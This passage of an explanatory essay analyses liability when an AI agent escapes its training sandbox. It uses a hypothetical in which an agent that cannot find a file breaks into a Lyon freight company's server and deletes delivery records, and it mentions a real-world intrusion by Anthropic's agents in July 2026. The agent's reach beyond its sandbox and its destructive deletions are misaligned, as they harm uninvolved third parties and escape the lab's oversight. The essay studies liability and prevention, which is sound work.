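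During training, the agent can't find the file and searches elsewhere. It gets into a server belonging to a freight company in Lyon and deletes delivery records. The company loses €400,000 and doesn't know why. Three weeks later, the lab reads old transcripts and discovers what happened.

| Who owes | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Lab | Whatever their contract promises, and from December 2027 a product with secure defaults |
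| Foundation | Lab | Almost nothing, since free licences normally disclaim any warranty |
| Lab | AI Office | A report within five days of the discovery, if Article 55 covers the run and the breach is serious |
| Lab | California | Probably nothing, because the harm is far too small |
| Lab | Freight company | Compensation if a court finds it at fault, but no prompt notice under any of these laws |
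| Vendor | Its other customers | Notice of the broken task only if a contract requires it |

The last entry assumes that the CRA's reporting duty doesn't apply. A missing file is an ordinary defect, and the flaw that let the agent into the freight company's server was not in the vendor's product.

The freight company can't use the Product Liability Directive, because it is a company and the records it lost were business records. Its best claim is under French law, which would normally govern a case about damage in France. French law lets victims recover financial losses from anyone whose carelessness caused them. The lab looks careless, since it ran an agent on a network it had never tested. The vendor sold a broken task, but it can reply that a missing file should lead to a failed attempt, not an intrusion. The claim against the foundation is weakest, because it told its users that they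 were responsible for isolation.

The freight company first has to find out whom to sue. Lowenstein Sandler points out in a later alert that, in the real incidents, the party that caused the harm also held the main evidence. The firm advises companies to ask for contracts that require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment. Such contracts work between businesses that deal with each other, but the freight company has never heard of the lab, the vendor or the foundation.

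The freight company may have legal duties of its own, however. If the deleted records included customers' personal data, EU data protection law requires the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. That deadline would be shorter than the one for the lab whose agent deleted the records.

No rule specifically requires anyone in the case to test the sandbox's boundary before the run, although a court or the AI Office might decide that a careful lab would have done so. No rule requires the vendor to state what network access a task needs, or the framework's maintainers to pass that information on.

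### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law decide such cases by placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the accidents they prevent, and society won't pay for more expensive precautions by somebody else.

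Suppose that each party in the Lyon case had one precaution available:

| Precaution | Cost | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor checks the files and network needs of all 5,000 tasks, at €5 each | €25,000 | Every lab that buys the batch |
| The foundation adds a network setting and refuses to start tasks without one | €10,000 | Every team that upgrades |
| The lab tries to reach an outside address from its sandbox | €100 | One run |

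If one untested run in 500 leads to a €400,000 loss, the expected loss is €800 per run. The lab's €100 test is therefore worth doing, and it is also the cheapest precaution for a single run.

The answer changes if we count everyone who uses the framework. If 300 teams each start 50 runs a year, testing every run costs €1.5 million a year, while the foundation's change costs €10,000 once. The foundation then looks like the cheapest cost avoider. But its setting works only if teams upgrade and fill it in correctly, which requires information from the vendor. Once most sandboxes are closed by default, the remaining accidents will tend to come from exceptions labs have approved, such as a package mirror, so the lab may again be the cheapest cost avoider.

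The main objection to Calabresi's test when several parties share a system is that the cheapest avoider may be a combination of parties, and it can change as soon as one of them improves its part. A court reviewing a single accident will also tend to notice the inexpensive check that the lab skipped, and may overlook a change that would have protected 300 teams.

Making the foundation liable has another drawback. The foundation earns nothing from the framework, so a single €400,000 judgment could lead it to stop publishing. The open-source exemptions in all three European laws avoid this, but they leave the party best able to fix the problem for everyone with little legal reason to do so.

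In 1972, Calabresi and his co-author Douglas Melamed suggested that if it is unclear who can avoid an accident most cheaply, the cost should fall on whoever can most easily persuade or pay the right party to act. In the Lyon case, that is the lab. It can demand a list of network needs from the vendor before buying, and its engineers can write the missing setting and offer it to the foundation. The freight company could do neither. The argument is strongest for the biggest developers, because a small lab would have less influence over a large vendor.

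This solution works only if victims find out who harmed them. The lab's test costs €100 and prevents an expected loss of €800. If fewer than one in eight victims traced the damage to the lab and recovered the full amount, the lab would save money by skipping the test. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached in July 2026 had noticed the intrusion by Anthropic's agents.
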